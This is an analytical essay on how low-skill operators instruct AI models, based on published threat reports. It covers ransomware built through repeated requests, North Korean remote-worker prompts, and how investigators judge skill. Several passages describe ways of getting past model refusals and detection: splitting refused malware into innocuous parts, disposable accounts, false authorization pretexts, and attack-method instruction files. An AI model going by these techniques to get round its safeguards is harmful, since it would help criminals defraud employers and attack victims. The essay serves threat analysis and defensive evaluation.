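# How low-skill misusers instruct AI agents: evidence from threat-intelligence reports

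## What threat reports reveal about prompts and what they leave out

Companies that build large AI models and security teams that investigate computer crime publish threat reports, which describe people they have caught using those models for theft, fraud, extortion or espionage. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has published threat reports since February 2024 and had covered more than 40 networks of abusers by the time of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first in 2025.

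An operator is the person who gives an AI system its instructions. Some operators in these reports are experienced intruders who wanted to work faster. Others, as far as investigators could judge, are low-skill, meaning they could not have done the technical work without AI. The evidence for that label varies a good deal in quality.

Developers test their models on harmful or difficult tasks, using prompts that testers write. How much these tests reveal about crime by low-skill operators depends partly on whether those operators write similar prompts. Threat reports are a major public source on that question, but they have a different purpose. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes that purpose as helping industry and society identify and avoid threats. The reports include prompts where doing so serves that purpose.

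### How operators instruct a coding agent

A chatbot replies with text, which the person must then act on. A coding agent writes code, runs it, reads the output and chooses the next command, for as many steps as the job takes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepts commands in plain language and works in a terminal, the text window programmers use to control a computer. The code and tools that let a model act over many steps are called its scaffolding. Operators can add their own, for instance to run several agents in parallel.

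The simplest instruction is a single message that states a goal. The operator can then send follow-up messages to correct or extend what the agent produced, a process called iteration. An operator can also write an instruction file, which the agent reads as standing guidance in every session. Claude Code's instruction file is called CLAUDE.md. A software team might use it to record house style, while the extortionist in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) filled it with preferred methods of attack.

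Instruction files make prompts harder to interpret, because an operator who has written two pages of standing rules can type five words and get behavior that those words don't explain. This practice has spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes propagandists who reused doctrine files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. One operator in Bangladesh used a program to send requests, each for a fixed batch of 15 invented headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts, so counting those requests would mostly measure how often the program ran.

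Some operators add a pretext, a false account of purpose or authority that makes a request look legitimate. The extortionist claimed to be testing networks under official contracts. A model may still refuse, or the code may not work. Persistence means continuing after such a refusal or failure, either on the same project or on the same target. The intruder in AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), an account from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, kept a campaign going for more than five weeks but dropped individual targets that proved hard.

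### How investigators find cases, and which ones they publish

Developers start from what their own systems flag, so the cases in threat reports are not a random sample. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that check users' messages for harmful requests and check the model's answers too. It also summarizes usage automatically, because no team could read all of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) names two techniques for this, the analysis tool Clio and hierarchical summarization, and describes the company's investigators as a "safety net" for harms that routine detection misses.

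Detection also depends on people. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a short description of the team's work, lists enforcement staff, intelligence partners and open sources alongside the detection tools. The cases came to light through a similar mix of sources. Investigators found the 2025 extortion campaign while searching for misuse, and Anthropic used Clio to find a Russian-speaking malware developer. Public reporting and private exchanges between companies led Anthropic to a large group of North Korean remote workers, and a tip from a research project that tracks the Wagner mercenary group led it to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

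A single message often isn't enough to detect misuse. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests that could come from anyone, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website, so its investigators look for patterns of behavior over time. An operator who makes two innocent-looking requests and leaves is therefore hard to catch, and the reports probably include few such people.

Security teams outside the AI companies can get evidence from the criminals' own machines. AWS, for example, found a server where the operator had left working files open to the public. *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), from the security company Check Point, reports that every operation it covered came to light through the attackers' own security lapses or through monitoring by AI providers, and none through the victims' defenses. Attackers who avoid these lapses and run a model on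 their own hardware may never appear in any report.

Threat reports also cover only the cases that someone chose to write up. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it had picked the most notable and novel. In its first report, it had called the cases representative of broader patterns, but also said it chose them because they illustrated trends clearly. Both descriptions may be true, since a case can illustrate a trend without being typical of the people in it, but readers can't use either to estimate how common any kind of misuse is. Even the largest collection, the 832 banned accounts in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), includes only accounts with enough detail to classify.

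Threat reports probably skew the picture of low-skill operators in two ways, though no source measures either. Careless people are easier to catch, so the reports may contain too many of them. The reports also likely overstate how often amateurs persist and how often they succeed, because a novice who asks for malware, is refused and gives up leaves investigators almost nothing to write about.

At least one published case describes misusers giving up, but it contains no prompts. Automated checks banned two of the four accounts that a North Korean group had just created, and the group abandoned the other two without typing anything into them.

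### Four kinds of evidence about a prompt

The most direct evidence available to readers is a recovered log of the messages an operator sent. The main example is the set of 1,088 prompts that researchers recovered from the servers of a person who broke into Mexican government agencies. Check Point Research contrasts it with Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure of a Chinese espionage campaign, which independent researchers disputed because it included no technical indicators for others to check. With a log, investigators can establish the order of events, including what the operator typed right after a refusal. The public still depends on the investigators to choose which messages to publish and how to translate them.

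The next source of evidence is the files the operator left behind, such as plans, notes, stolen data and source code. The AI produced most of these, so an investigator has to infer the request from the output. The files that AWS found included the operator's own notes on what had gone wrong, so they are good evidence of failures but rather poor evidence of how the prompts were worded. AWS describes one request in some detail, but only in paraphrase. The operator gave the AI a map of a victim's internal network and asked for a plan to get further in.

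A simulated excerpt is a prompt or output reconstructed for illustration in a report. Anthropic used many in August 2025 and labeled them as simulated. In the simulated instruction file, short descriptions in square brackets replace the operative text. Readers can learn which topics the file covered, and roughly in what order, but should not draw conclusions from its wording or length. Excerpts that look natural are more misleading. The simulated questions from North Korean workers contain spelling mistakes, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the workers made them or Anthropic added them for realism.

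Analysts' descriptions are the furthest from the prompt, because an investigator characterizes the requests without reproducing them. OpenAI's October 2025 report relies largely on such descriptions in its coverage of hacking, such as that operators asked for help with debugging or wanted the tone of an email adjusted. Guru and colleagues' findings are a step further removed, since they summarized each account's activity and then extracted attack techniques from the summaries. However, a description can cover months of activity or hundreds of accounts, while a log covers one person.

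Companies probably withhold exact prompts to prevent further misuse and protect private information, though this is an inference from what they do. A pretext that worked once may work again for anyone who copies it, and exact wording would help other operators guess what the classifiers detect. Messages from a live intrusion also contain other people's secrets. The request that AWS paraphrased included working credentials for the victim's systems. OpenAI redacted the scammers' documents that it reproduced, and Guru and colleagues anonymized their data. Companies do publish some harmless fragments, such as the Bangladeshi operator's boast, quoted by Anthropic, that "no one knows the news is fake."

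Even the best evidence has two gaps. Operators often use more than one AI service, as the AWS intruder did, and each developer sees only the conversations on its own service. Developers also can't tell from a message alone whether its claims are true. Scammers told ChatGPT about hundreds of targets and thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI says it could not verify those figures.

### How analysts judge skill

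The sign of low skill that analysts cite most readily is dependence on AI. Anthropic judged that a ransomware seller in Britain could not implement encryption or fix faults without Claude. Its investigators saw an account asking Claude for that help and inferred the inability, which Anthropic signals with words such as "appears" and "seemingly." The same August 2025 report describes the malware developer found through Clio, who knew the internals of Windows well and also relied heavily on Claude to write the code. Heavy reliance on its own is therefore weak evidence of low skill.

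Inability to debug without help is a stronger sign of low skill, because it results in observable failures. The intruder in the AWS report could follow plans that an AI had written but could not repair an attack that went wrong or adapt when a network differed from the plan. AWS rated this person's skill as low to medium. Some of the targets were well protected, and an expert might have failed against those too, so how the intruder failed matters as well as how often.

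Prompts can reveal how skilled a user is. Someone who asks what an ordinary line of configuration means probably does not know. OpenAI's analysts used prompts to infer both skill and the lack of it. They noted that many of one Russian speaker's prompts required deep knowledge of Windows, while a Chinese-language group discussed the finer points of an encryption method but then protected its traffic with a single unchanging key. OpenAI called that group's work consistent with a "technically competent but unsophisticated actor."

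Forum history and poor operational security (failure to hide one's own tracks) are weaker signs of low skill. The British seller's advertisements on criminal forums show that someone was trying to sell ransomware, but not who could have written it. AWS took the unencrypted files on an open server as a sign that its intruder lacked skill. But a French-speaking data thief in Anthropic's 2026 report exposed the addresses and access tokens of their own machines while running a system that had searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys. That leak could have come from a capable engineer being careless or from an amateur with a capable agent.

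Investigators used to infer an attacker's skill and resources from the quality of the work, but when an AI agent does the work, good output is evidence of the agent's ability. They once took a large set of custom tools in several programming languages as a sign of a funded team. AWS found such a set and attributed it to one person or a very small group using AI. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that, in the 832 banned accounts, the least skilled actors used about 16 attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

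This leaves room for a circular argument. An analyst sees that an operator asked AI for everything, concludes that the operator has little skill, and then cites the case as proof that AI lets people with little skill do advanced work. To avoid this, the analyst needs evidence of the operator's skill level other than the amount of AI use, such as a failure that a competent person would have fixed or biographical details. Anthropic had biographical details for two members of a Chinese espionage group, whom it identified as computing undergraduates, one of them with an internship at a security company. It has published nothing comparable for most supposed novices.

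### Uplift, and the tests that try to predict it

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with AI than without it. Anthropic frames it as additional harm and looks at speed, scale and depth. Threat reports cover only what an operator did with AI, because nobody can observe the same operator attempting the same crime without it.

The companies also use different standards to judge how much a model helped. OpenAI found no evidence that its models gave the Russian-speaking malware developer anything unavailable from public resources. Two months earlier, Anthropic had stressed what the British ransomware seller could not have done alone. Anthropic's comparison is the relevant one for low-skill operators, because most people still cannot write ransomware even though public tutorials on encryption have existed for decades. But it depends on judging the operator's skill correctly.

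Testers try to find out in advance what a model would contribute. Capability tests check whether a model can do a task, such as breaking into a practice network, and refusal tests check whether it declines a harmful one. In capability tests, testers put much of their effort into elicitation, which means the prompting, tools and scaffolding that draw out a model's full ability. This makes sense for finding the upper limit of what a model can do, but an amateur would not normally know how to do the same.

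An amateur may not need to know how to build an attack framework, because these are now free to download. Anthropic found several operators using them or modified versions of them. Someone who writes far worse prompts than a professional tester could still be using much of the same scaffolding.

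## Malware built piece by piece through repeated requests

Some operators use no attack framework. When Anthropic sorted its 2026 cases by how much the AI did without supervision, the lowest group was people who just talked to Claude, treating it as an engineering assistant while they made malware (software designed to damage, spy on or take over a computer). Two people in its 2025 reports seem to belong in that group too. Both built malware in stages through repeated requests to Claude, and Anthropic judged that neither could have made it alone. If low-skill operators have a recognizable way of asking for things, these two cases should show it.

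### The novice and the ransomware seller

In its March 2025 report, Anthropic described a novice who had been building two sets of tools. One, apparently meant for doxing (finding and publishing people's private details), began with basic functions that were probably someone else's ready-made code. It ended with facial recognition and a scanner for the dark web, the part of the internet reachable only with special software. The other was a malware builder, a program that produces malicious files to order. The first version generated batch scripts, text files of Windows commands. The last version had a full graphical interface and produced files intended to evade security software and keep the attacker's access to a machine.

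Anthropic says it observed this growth, but it inferred the low skill, and it explains that inference only by saying that the person had "limited formal coding skills." Taken literally, that would also describe a good self-taught programmer. The crude starting point is better evidence, because someone who could already write a graphical malware builder would have less reason to begin with batch scripts. Still, many competent people start with something crude to test an idea, so the evidence of low skill is fairly weak. Anthropic also could not confirm that anyone deployed the malware. It calls the files "undetectable" without making clear whether the person achieved this or only aimed for it.

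The other case is the British ransomware seller, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-5004. (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, its label for people it has caught abusing AI.) Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand money to unlock them. The seller charged other criminals $400 for the program alone or $800 for a kit with a console for managing victims. A separate tool for hiding Windows programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. The seller advertised the products as being for education and research only. That disclaimer was meant for readers of the advertisements, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the seller told Claude anything similar, so it should not count as a pretext.

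Anthropic analyzed the ransomware and found it capable. But the evidence that the seller depended on Claude is mostly the requests for help, because Anthropic's other details concern the business more than the programming: three price tiers, demonstration videos, a hidden website and an encrypted email account.

Anthropic also gives no dates for the seller's work with Claude and names no buyers or victims. It reproduces what it calls the initial sales offering, from January 17, 2025, but without dates for that work, readers can't tell how much of the product on sale that day came from Claude. If the seller already had working ransomware before the prompting began, "seemingly complete dependency" would be too strong. If Claude wrote the first version too, the case that the seller had little skill is stronger, though it still rests mostly on how much they asked for.

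### What "continued directional prompting" could mean

Anthropic divides the ransomware's development into three stages. The early version had basic encryption and some ability to evade security software. The next added features that made the program harder for researchers to analyze and the victim's files harder to recover. The latest added more advanced ways to get the program running on a victim's machine, along with command-and-control infrastructure, the servers and software an attacker uses to manage infected computers. Anthropic says the program grew more sophisticated as the seller provided "continued directional prompting."

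That phrase indicates that the seller made repeated requests over several rounds of additions to the same project, rather than asking for finished ransomware in one message. It also indicates that the seller directed the work while Claude wrote much of the code.

Anthropic's report omits most of the details a tester would want for imitating the seller. It includes no prompts, real or simulated, from either case. It also doesn't give the number or length of the requests, or specify whether the seller used a chat window or a coding agent.

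The term "directional prompting" doesn't show whether the seller or Claude chose each new feature, which is the most important missing fact for judging the seller's skill. Anthropic identifies two of the ransomware's evasion methods by their established technical names. The seller may have asked for those methods by name, which would mean they knew at least the vocabulary, possibly from the forums where they advertised. Or the seller may have complained that antivirus software kept catching the program, and Claude picked the methods. In that case, the seller could have known almost nothing about how the ransomware worked.

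The order of the stages is also weak evidence of the developer's skill, because an expert working alone would probably have followed roughly the same order. Ransomware that can't encrypt anything is useless, so every developer has to start with encryption, and a console for managing victims isn't needed until there is malware to infect them with.

It is also unclear whether these operators learned anything. In March, Anthropic suggested that AI could "flatten the learning curve," which implies that the novice was getting better at the work. In August, it wrote that competence was "outsourced rather than acquired." Someone who is learning should ask more specific questions over the months and stop asking about what they already understand, while someone who is outsourcing might still send the same sort of request at the end as at the beginning. An investigator could check for this by reading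 the messages in order. Anthropic has the messages and may have checked, but it published only the stages that the software went through.

Neither account mentions a refusal. Claude may never have refused these people, or Anthropic may have left the refusals out. The only evidence of how either person reacted to failure is a remark that the seller could not troubleshoot without AI, which suggests that code sometimes broke and the seller came back to get it fixed.

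### Skilled operators asked in pieces too

The August 2025 report also covers the Russian-speaking malware developer whom Anthropic found with Clio. The developer knew Windows well and used Claude through the chat website, Claude Code and the API, which lets other software send requests. The malware posed as ordinary applications, such as video-call software. Within two hours of Claude generating the code, samples appeared on VirusTotal, a public service that scans suspicious files, uploaded from Russia, Britain and Ukraine. Anthropic took this as a sign that the malware may have been deployed. The developer could also have been checking whether antivirus programs detected the latest version, though uploads from three countries make that less likely to be the only explanation.

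Anthropic put this developer and the British seller under the same label, "no-code malware," which suggests a person who can't program. It says the developer was methodical and iterated on code with Claude to improve evasion and reliability, which would describe the seller just as well. That description appears word for word in another case study in the same report, about someone who used Claude to profile victims from stolen data. It may therefore not be specific to this developer, and it is poor evidence of how anyone wrote prompts.

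In its March report, Anthropic similarly described both the novice and an operator with "sophisticated development skills" who was trying to break into security cameras. The operator had Claude rewrite a toolkit for easier maintenance, write scripts to collect web addresses, and improve the user interface. A novice could have made any of these modest requests.

OpenAI's cases show more clearly why a skilled person would make small requests. One reason is concealment. OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) describes a Russian speaker who knew Windows internals and hid malware in a fake copy of a popular add-on for video games. The operator registered ChatGPT accounts with temporary email addresses, used each for one conversation about one improvement to the code, then abandoned it and opened another. In one conversation, they asked ChatGPT to debug a web request they couldn't get to work.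 An analyst who saw only that account might have taken its owner for a beginner.

OpenAI treated the disposable accounts as operational security, which is surely right. Using them was also harder for the operator than holding one long conversation. Each new account began with no history of the project, so the operator had to keep track of the whole program, decide which part needed work next, and explain that part from scratch. Someone with little understanding could perhaps have managed by pasting in the entire program each time, but the habit suggests skill, if anything. OpenAI's routine checks for hacking-related abuse still found the accounts.

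Refusals are another reason to ask in pieces. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation: Russian-speaking malware tooling* (2025), ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious programs, so the operator asked for building blocks that were not harmful in themselves. OpenAI thinks the operator then assembled them elsewhere, but it could not see that happen. The same code came back across several conversations, which OpenAI took as a sign of continuing development. The operator kept working on the same project after being refused, and at least got usable code.

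Splitting a forbidden program into permitted parts requires knowing what the parts are and how they fit together, so asking for pieces in this case is evidence of skill. A novice who is refused a complete program may not know what to ask for next, unless another source, possibly another AI model, lists the parts. Refusing only the finished product could therefore stop more novices than experts. OpenAI's cases can't confirm this, since threat reports probably miss most novices who give up.

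The operator who sent prompts that needed deep knowledge of Windows also asked for help with chores such as generating passwords in bulk and automating job applications. Skilled people delegate easy tasks too, so a sample of only this person's easy requests would have been badly misleading about their skill. In a heading, OpenAI's full October report calls the work "vibe-coding," a popular term for describing a program to an AI and accepting what it writes without much checking. The details under that heading describe someone who knew the field, although the label, like Anthropic's "no-code," sounds like a judgment of skill.

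A group may also divide its work among accounts. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation: Korean-language malware support* (2025) describes a cluster in which each account kept to one narrow task, such as converting browser extensions or configuring a private network. Viewed alone, each account would have looked like a developer working on one small problem. But many of the accounts were active in the same short periods, and the cluster looks like the work of an organized team. OpenAI noted similarities to North Korean operations but did not attribute the accounts to North Korea.

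Some misusers mainly want to save time. The Chinese-language group whose weak encryption key OpenAI noticed asked for code snippets and checklists to speed up routine tasks, and for help repairing programs it already had. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Operation: Phishing and scripting support* (2025), it also asked for small edits to phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords or opening malicious files. The group would adjust the tone or swap in a regional term but leave implausible example contact details in the signature. OpenAI judged that the group wanted speed and fluent language more than new methods of attack.

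Asking for debugging help does not mark someone as an amateur either. OpenAI's *Cyber threat actors* (2025) describes accounts, potentially linked to North Korean state hacking groups, that also used ChatGPT for coding help and debugging. While troubleshooting, one of them revealed web addresses hosting malicious files that security companies apparently had not seen before, which is a good reason for investigators to read debugging requests closely.

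### Why small requests are poor evidence of low skill

Nothing in these cases suggests that low-skill operators ask for malware piece by piece more often than skilled ones, so the cases give no reason to treat the practice as a sign of low skill. The two operators whom Anthropic considered dependent on AI built their malware this way, like nearly all the others, for reasons that included hiding, getting around refusals and saving effort. Using AI for malware at all is even weaker evidence of low skill, since 67.3% of the 832 banned accounts that Anthropic analyzed used it for tasks such as malware development, according to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026).

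Each company also sees only its own part of a project, which OpenAI's Ben Nimmo called "just a glimpse" in Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). A project that looks fragmentary from inside ChatGPT might look coherent to someone who could also see the operator's other conversations and the code they wrote themselves. Operators may also seem more dependent on AI than they are. If a person writes half of a program unaided and asks Claude for the other half, Anthropic mostly sees the half they couldn't or didn't want to write.

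Someone who understands a technique can rely heavily on a model just to avoid typing it out, as the Russian-speaking Claude user showed, so heavy reliance doesn't prove a lack of skill. It is still some evidence of one, and the best argument for this is that dependent operators ask for everything. A skilled developer might hand over only the tedious parts, whereas the British seller apparently needed help with the encryption, the evasion and the repairs, which is probably why Anthropic found the case striking.

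The content of those requests would be more useful for judging skill than their size. The North Korean remote workers' short requests for help, at least in Anthropic's simulated versions, include questions about what an ordinary line of code means. The person's responses to the model's mistakes would also help. A competent developer will often point to the fault, or reject a suggestion and say why, while someone who can't read the code can only report that it still doesn't work. An expert in a hurry might do that too, so a few such messages prove little, but months of them without a single correction would be fairly convincing. Anthropic's investigators may have seen this pattern from the British seller. If so, describing it publicly would have made a stronger case than listing the finished ransomware's features.

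### Do OpenAI and Anthropic disagree?

OpenAI's conclusions about malware in 2025 sound much calmer than Anthropic's. OpenAI said the ScopeCreep malware's capabilities were "not particularly novel," and it found no novel capability in any of the hacking cases it reported in October. Anthropic wrote in August that AI had "effectively removed" the technical barrier to developing ransomware. Someone who read both might think OpenAI was playing down the danger or Anthropic was exaggerating it.

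Anthropic and OpenAI were mostly applying different standards for uplift. A model can offer only what is already public and still enable someone to make ransomware who couldn't before. Anthropic called the British seller's product "novel malware," but although the program was new, its evasion methods already had established names, so it probably wouldn't have counted as novel under OpenAI's test.

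They also studied different people. OpenAI credited the Russian speakers with real knowledge of Windows, called the Chinese-language group competent, and did not describe any operator in these clusters as a novice. A model can save a competent developer some time, but it can do far more for someone who can't program, so readers can learn little about novices from findings about competent developers.

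Both companies have since made statements closer to the other's position. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that none of the hacking operations in its new report depended on an entirely novel technique. In its view, AI had changed the economics by reducing the labor and skill that a campaign required. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, a policy paper from April 2026, lists lower barriers to entry among the advantages that AI gives malicious actors.

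Anthropic's 2025 claim that AI had removed the barrier to ransomware is too strong. Supporting it would require a case in which someone who clearly lacked the skill made malware that clearly worked against real victims. The novice's malware has no confirmed deployment, and the seller's has no named victim. Only the Russian-speaking Claude user's malware and ScopeCreep show some sign of use outside the developer's own computer, and both developers knew Windows well. ScopeCreep also seems to have spread very little before OpenAI and the site hosting the malware shut it down. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern. They are consistent with AI having lowered the barrier by a lot, but also with novices producing impressive-looking malware that they had trouble getting to work on anyone.

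OpenAI's reassurance has a different weakness, which is that the findings of no novel capability discussed here all concern models from 2025 or earlier. Its reports from February and June 2026 contain no malware case studies. The February report covers scams, influence operations and an apparent attempt to target people in the United States, while the June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covers two Chinese propaganda campaigns. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The rating means OpenAI thought the model could meaningfully enable real-world harm, which it had not said about any of the models used by the operators in its 2025 cases.

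## North Korean remote workers who asked for help with every step

Anthropic's August 2025 report described North Koreans who used false identities to get remote programming jobs at Western technology companies, then used Claude to do the work. It included about twenty simulated messages to show how they wrote. Neither of Anthropic's malware cases includes examples of a novice's prompts, so these messages are the closest published substitute, although the workers were mostly building websites.

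The scheme is older than chatbots. Chollima Group, a team of researchers who track North Korean IT workers, says the country has sent thousands of them abroad since at least 2018. Their wages help pay for its nuclear weapons program. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) cites an 11-nation sanctions team's estimate that a worker typically earns $3,500 to $10,000 a month. US sanctions prohibit companies from employing these workers, so they apply under invented or stolen names.

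### Mostly ordinary web programming

Anthropic sorted the workers' use of Claude into four categories. Frontend development, building the parts of a website or app that users see and click on, made up 61% of the activity. General programming and scripting made up 26%, interview preparation 10%, and backend development, the server side that users don't see, 3%. Anthropic also judged about 80% of the use to be consistent with already having a job.

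These figures are rough. Anthropic doesn't say whether they count messages, conversations or accounts. The four categories add up to 100%, but none covers writing emails, inventing biographies or asking about Western customs, all of which appear in the simulated messages. The figures are good evidence that most of the activity was routine programming, but they can't show how often anyone asked a very basic question.

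### Four simulated messages

In a shorter summary of its report, Anthropic (2025) says its threat intelligence team created the prompts to demonstrate a lack of technical knowledge, or barriers of language and culture. The prompts therefore illustrate a conclusion Anthropic had already reached. This section goes through four of them.

The writer who asks "how to check go installed?" wants to know whether Go, a programming language, is on their computer. They don't name their operating system, but the same short command works on all the common ones. A first tutorial would cover this, so the writer is probably new to Go, though perhaps not to programming. An experienced Python developer could ask the same thing on the first day of a Go project.

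The prompt "for small to large how to do" is much harder to answer. The writer might want to sort a list in ascending order, make a page designed for phones fit a larger screen, or enlarge a picture. The assistant has to pick one meaning or ask. An earlier message might have made the meaning obvious, but Anthropic printed none.

The request "please revise my code" doesn't specify a fault or a goal. Even with the code, which the writer presumably pasted in, the model has to choose whether to fix an error, tidy the layout or make the program faster. Someone who can't read the code can't be more specific, but someone who can read it might type the same words in a hurry, so we can infer almost nothing about the writer's skill from this message.

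One worker asked, "How to setup this project, How can I develop?" The worker seems to have received a project that other people built, probably the employer's, and doesn't know how to run it. Such projects often come with instructions, which the worker either hasn't found or couldn't follow. The second question doesn't name a feature to build, which leaves the model without a defined task. A coding agent could search the files for clues, but Anthropic doesn't say whether these workers used one.

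A fifth message is better evidence of ignorance than the other four. In it, the worker asks what a database address means, and the address consists entirely of default settings like those in beginners' tutorials. Haste doesn't explain the question well, because a developer who worked with databases would recognize the address faster than they could paste it into a chat.

Technical vocabulary is less informative about a writer's skill. One writer asks how to set up Kafka, which passes streams of data between programs, on Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines. Few beginners would choose to do that, so the names probably came from a task the employer assigned. Someone can copy them without knowing what either tool is for.

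Some of the messages are longer. One asks for a summary of the writer's work at a previous company, lists the topics to cover, asks for simple English with no words that sound like AI, and says that the job requirements will follow. Another asks for a breakdown of the remote job market by programming language for every US state. These writers knew what a good résumé or market survey would contain and asked for it. Their vague messages are mostly about code. If the real messages had the same pattern, brevity is a sign that the writer doesn't know what matters in that task, and the same person could be vague about code but exact about job applications.

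The simulated messages contain very little evidence of iteration and none of persistence. In one, the writer asks whether a text makes sense and wants it revised to fit something above. None includes an error message, a complaint that the last answer didn't work, or a response to a refusal.

### Poor English, haste and shared accounts

Weak English makes a writer seem less technically able than they are. One way to correct for this is to rewrite each message in fluent English and check whether the question is still basic. The question about the database address is still basic. "Please revise my code" was already fluent and gives no indication of the writer's skill. "For small to large how to do" could be a beginner's question about sorting or a reasonable one about page layout. Two other messages are questions about an emoticon and a colleague's cheerful remark on a picnic, which have no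 bearing on programming ability.

The workers' spelling mistakes deserve even less weight. The same August report includes simulated documents, including a ransom note, that Anthropic attributes to Claude in the extortion case. These contain misspellings of "important," "amount" and "negotiation." Language models rarely misspell common words, so the people who prepared the report probably introduced at least some of the errors in its simulated material. A tester who copied the workers' typos might be copying mistakes made by Anthropic's staff.

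Workload could also explain short messages. The security company Recorded Future obtained screen recordings made by a group of these workers. Its report, *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations*, describes people who applied for at least 60 jobs a day. One managed at least four identities at once. Another interviewed for a job under one name while keeping open the email and chat windows of a second identity that already had a job. People this busy would write short prompts even if they were excellent programmers.

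It is also unclear how many people wrote the messages. North Korean workers often operate in teams, and the person behind an account may change with the time of day, according to *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a warning from several governments published by the FBI's internet crime center (IC3). Anthropic also pooled many accounts, so the person who didn't recognize a database address might not be the person who had to set up Kafka.

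### Did the workers depend on AI?

Anthropic calls the workers' dependence on AI "complete," though it qualified that word with "seemingly" for the British ransomware seller. It says the workers could not build basic frontend components without step-by-step guidance and needed help with routine debugging. As with the seller, Anthropic inferred this inability from the requests, and it does not describe a worker having to manage without AI. It also says the work satisfied employers but does not explain how it could know this.

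Anthropic concludes from this that AI has removed a limit on how many workers North Korea can send abroad. Earlier workers trained for years at institutions such as Kim Il Sung University, and the need for that training probably limited their number. Anthropic may be right, but it gives no figures on recruitment or training that would show a change.

Other evidence suggests that many of these workers can program. Chollima Group examined data that password-stealing malware had taken from five workers' computers between 2020 and 2022, almost certainly before any of them could have used ChatGPT. Four of the computers had standard programming tools installed. One of those also had professional software for taking finished programs apart to see how they work, and its owner had visited six security websites. Having the tools doesn't prove that the workers could use them, but anyone who held a programming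 job in those years had to write the code or find a colleague who could.

In July 2026, the joint IC3 alert still said that these workers "often possess high-level skills" in IT. It cites no evidence for this and may be repeating older warnings. It says the workers may use language models to write convincing messages in a second language, which a skilled programmer with poor English would also want to do.

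38 North describes thieves whose skill was uneven. In 2024, people who may have been North Korean IT workers stole about $62.5 million in cryptocurrency by exploiting the code of Munchables, a blockchain game. They then struggled to move the money and showed little ability to launder it. Their prompts might have made them look like experts or amateurs, depending on the task.

The screen recordings are the best support for Anthropic's view. In them, Recorded Future saw workers paste an interviewer's questions into ChatGPT and read out the answers word for word, even when the answers were wrong. Its analysts concluded that the workers had poor English, lacked expertise, or both. The recordings are more persuasive than a count of requests for help, because a competent engineer with decent English would have noticed at least some of the errors.

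Another recording shows a manager praising a worker's coding while complaining about last-minute absences. The praise may not reflect the worker's skill, since someone else may have written the code. Recorded Future also saw a worker chatting on Telegram with a contact who apparently helped with the job. The contact was about to take a day off for a birthday and advised the worker to find an easy assignment in the meantime. Some workers also set up customized versions of ChatGPT to help them after they were hired.

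The workers probably vary in skill, and Anthropic probably saw mainly those who needed the most help, since a strong programmer who never used Claude would not be in its data. The evidence of low skill is moderately good for some of these workers and weak for the group as a whole. For those some, it is somewhat better than the evidence about the ransomware seller, because it includes their requests and, in the recordings, mistakes they didn't notice.

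### Core operators and contractors

OpenAI described similar schemes in its June 2025 report, but divided the users into two likely types. Core operators, who ran the schemes, tried to automate résumé writing, asked about building tools to track applications, and drafted advertisements to recruit helpers. The others, possibly contractors, used ChatGPT to complete application tasks and to write messages asking the core operators about payment and which identity to use. Some of these users may have been in Africa, posing as job applicants.

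The two companies agree that the workers used AI at nearly every step, including live interviews and coding tests, but they describe the prompts differently. OpenAI says the users produced résumés at scale with "detailed prompts, instructions, and automation loops," which are much more elaborate than "please revise my code." It doesn't say that anyone was unable to program, and the loops suggest that at least one person could, or had an AI that could.

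The two companies' accounts don't necessarily contradict each other. OpenAI wrote mostly about people trying to get hired, while about 80% of the use Anthropic saw was consistent with already having a job. Anthropic's simulated messages are also more detailed when they concern job applications. Still, Anthropic wrote about the North Korean workers as a single group, and OpenAI's division of them into separate groups shows that this could be misleading. A contractor paid to fill in forms might send simple questions all day without being typical of the people who planned the operation.

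OpenAI was also more cautious about the users' identity and results. It could not determine their location or nationality, and said only that their behavior was consistent with known North Korean schemes. It said it could not independently assess whether they succeeded.

### Why the messages look harmless

Almost nothing in the simulated messages would worry someone who read them one at a time. Students and new employees also ask how to install a programming language or get a project running, and the right response is to help them. The code is usually harmless too. The security company Huntress, quoted in TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes*, says these workers often do "the legitimate work they were hired to do." Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) similarly describes the problem as large-scale misuse of legitimate access. Helping is harmful here because the person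 asking is deceiving an employer and sending the wages to a government under sanctions.

The messages about inventing an identity are a partial exception. In Anthropic's versions, one writer asks which country a woman's name comes from and which country a university is in, and requests examples of a home location and a phone number in Australia. A novelist or someone testing a web form could ask any one of these. Together they look like an attempt to create a false identity, although a model still couldn't determine what the identity was for. Some requests in OpenAI's account are more suspicious individually, such as those for advice on making a company laptop appear to be in a different country from its user.

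Employers also have difficulty seeing the scale of the operation. Alexander Leslie of Recorded Future says in ITPro's *The scale of PurpleDelta's operation is easy to miss* that a company sees only one application, while the group he studied had applied to more than 1,100 companies.

This helps explain why Anthropic needed outside information to find the accounts. After banning them, Anthropic improved its tools for matching activity on Claude against known technical traces of such schemes. A stricter message filter would have caught very few of these workers unless it also blocked many people learning to program, a problem that also affects refusal tests.

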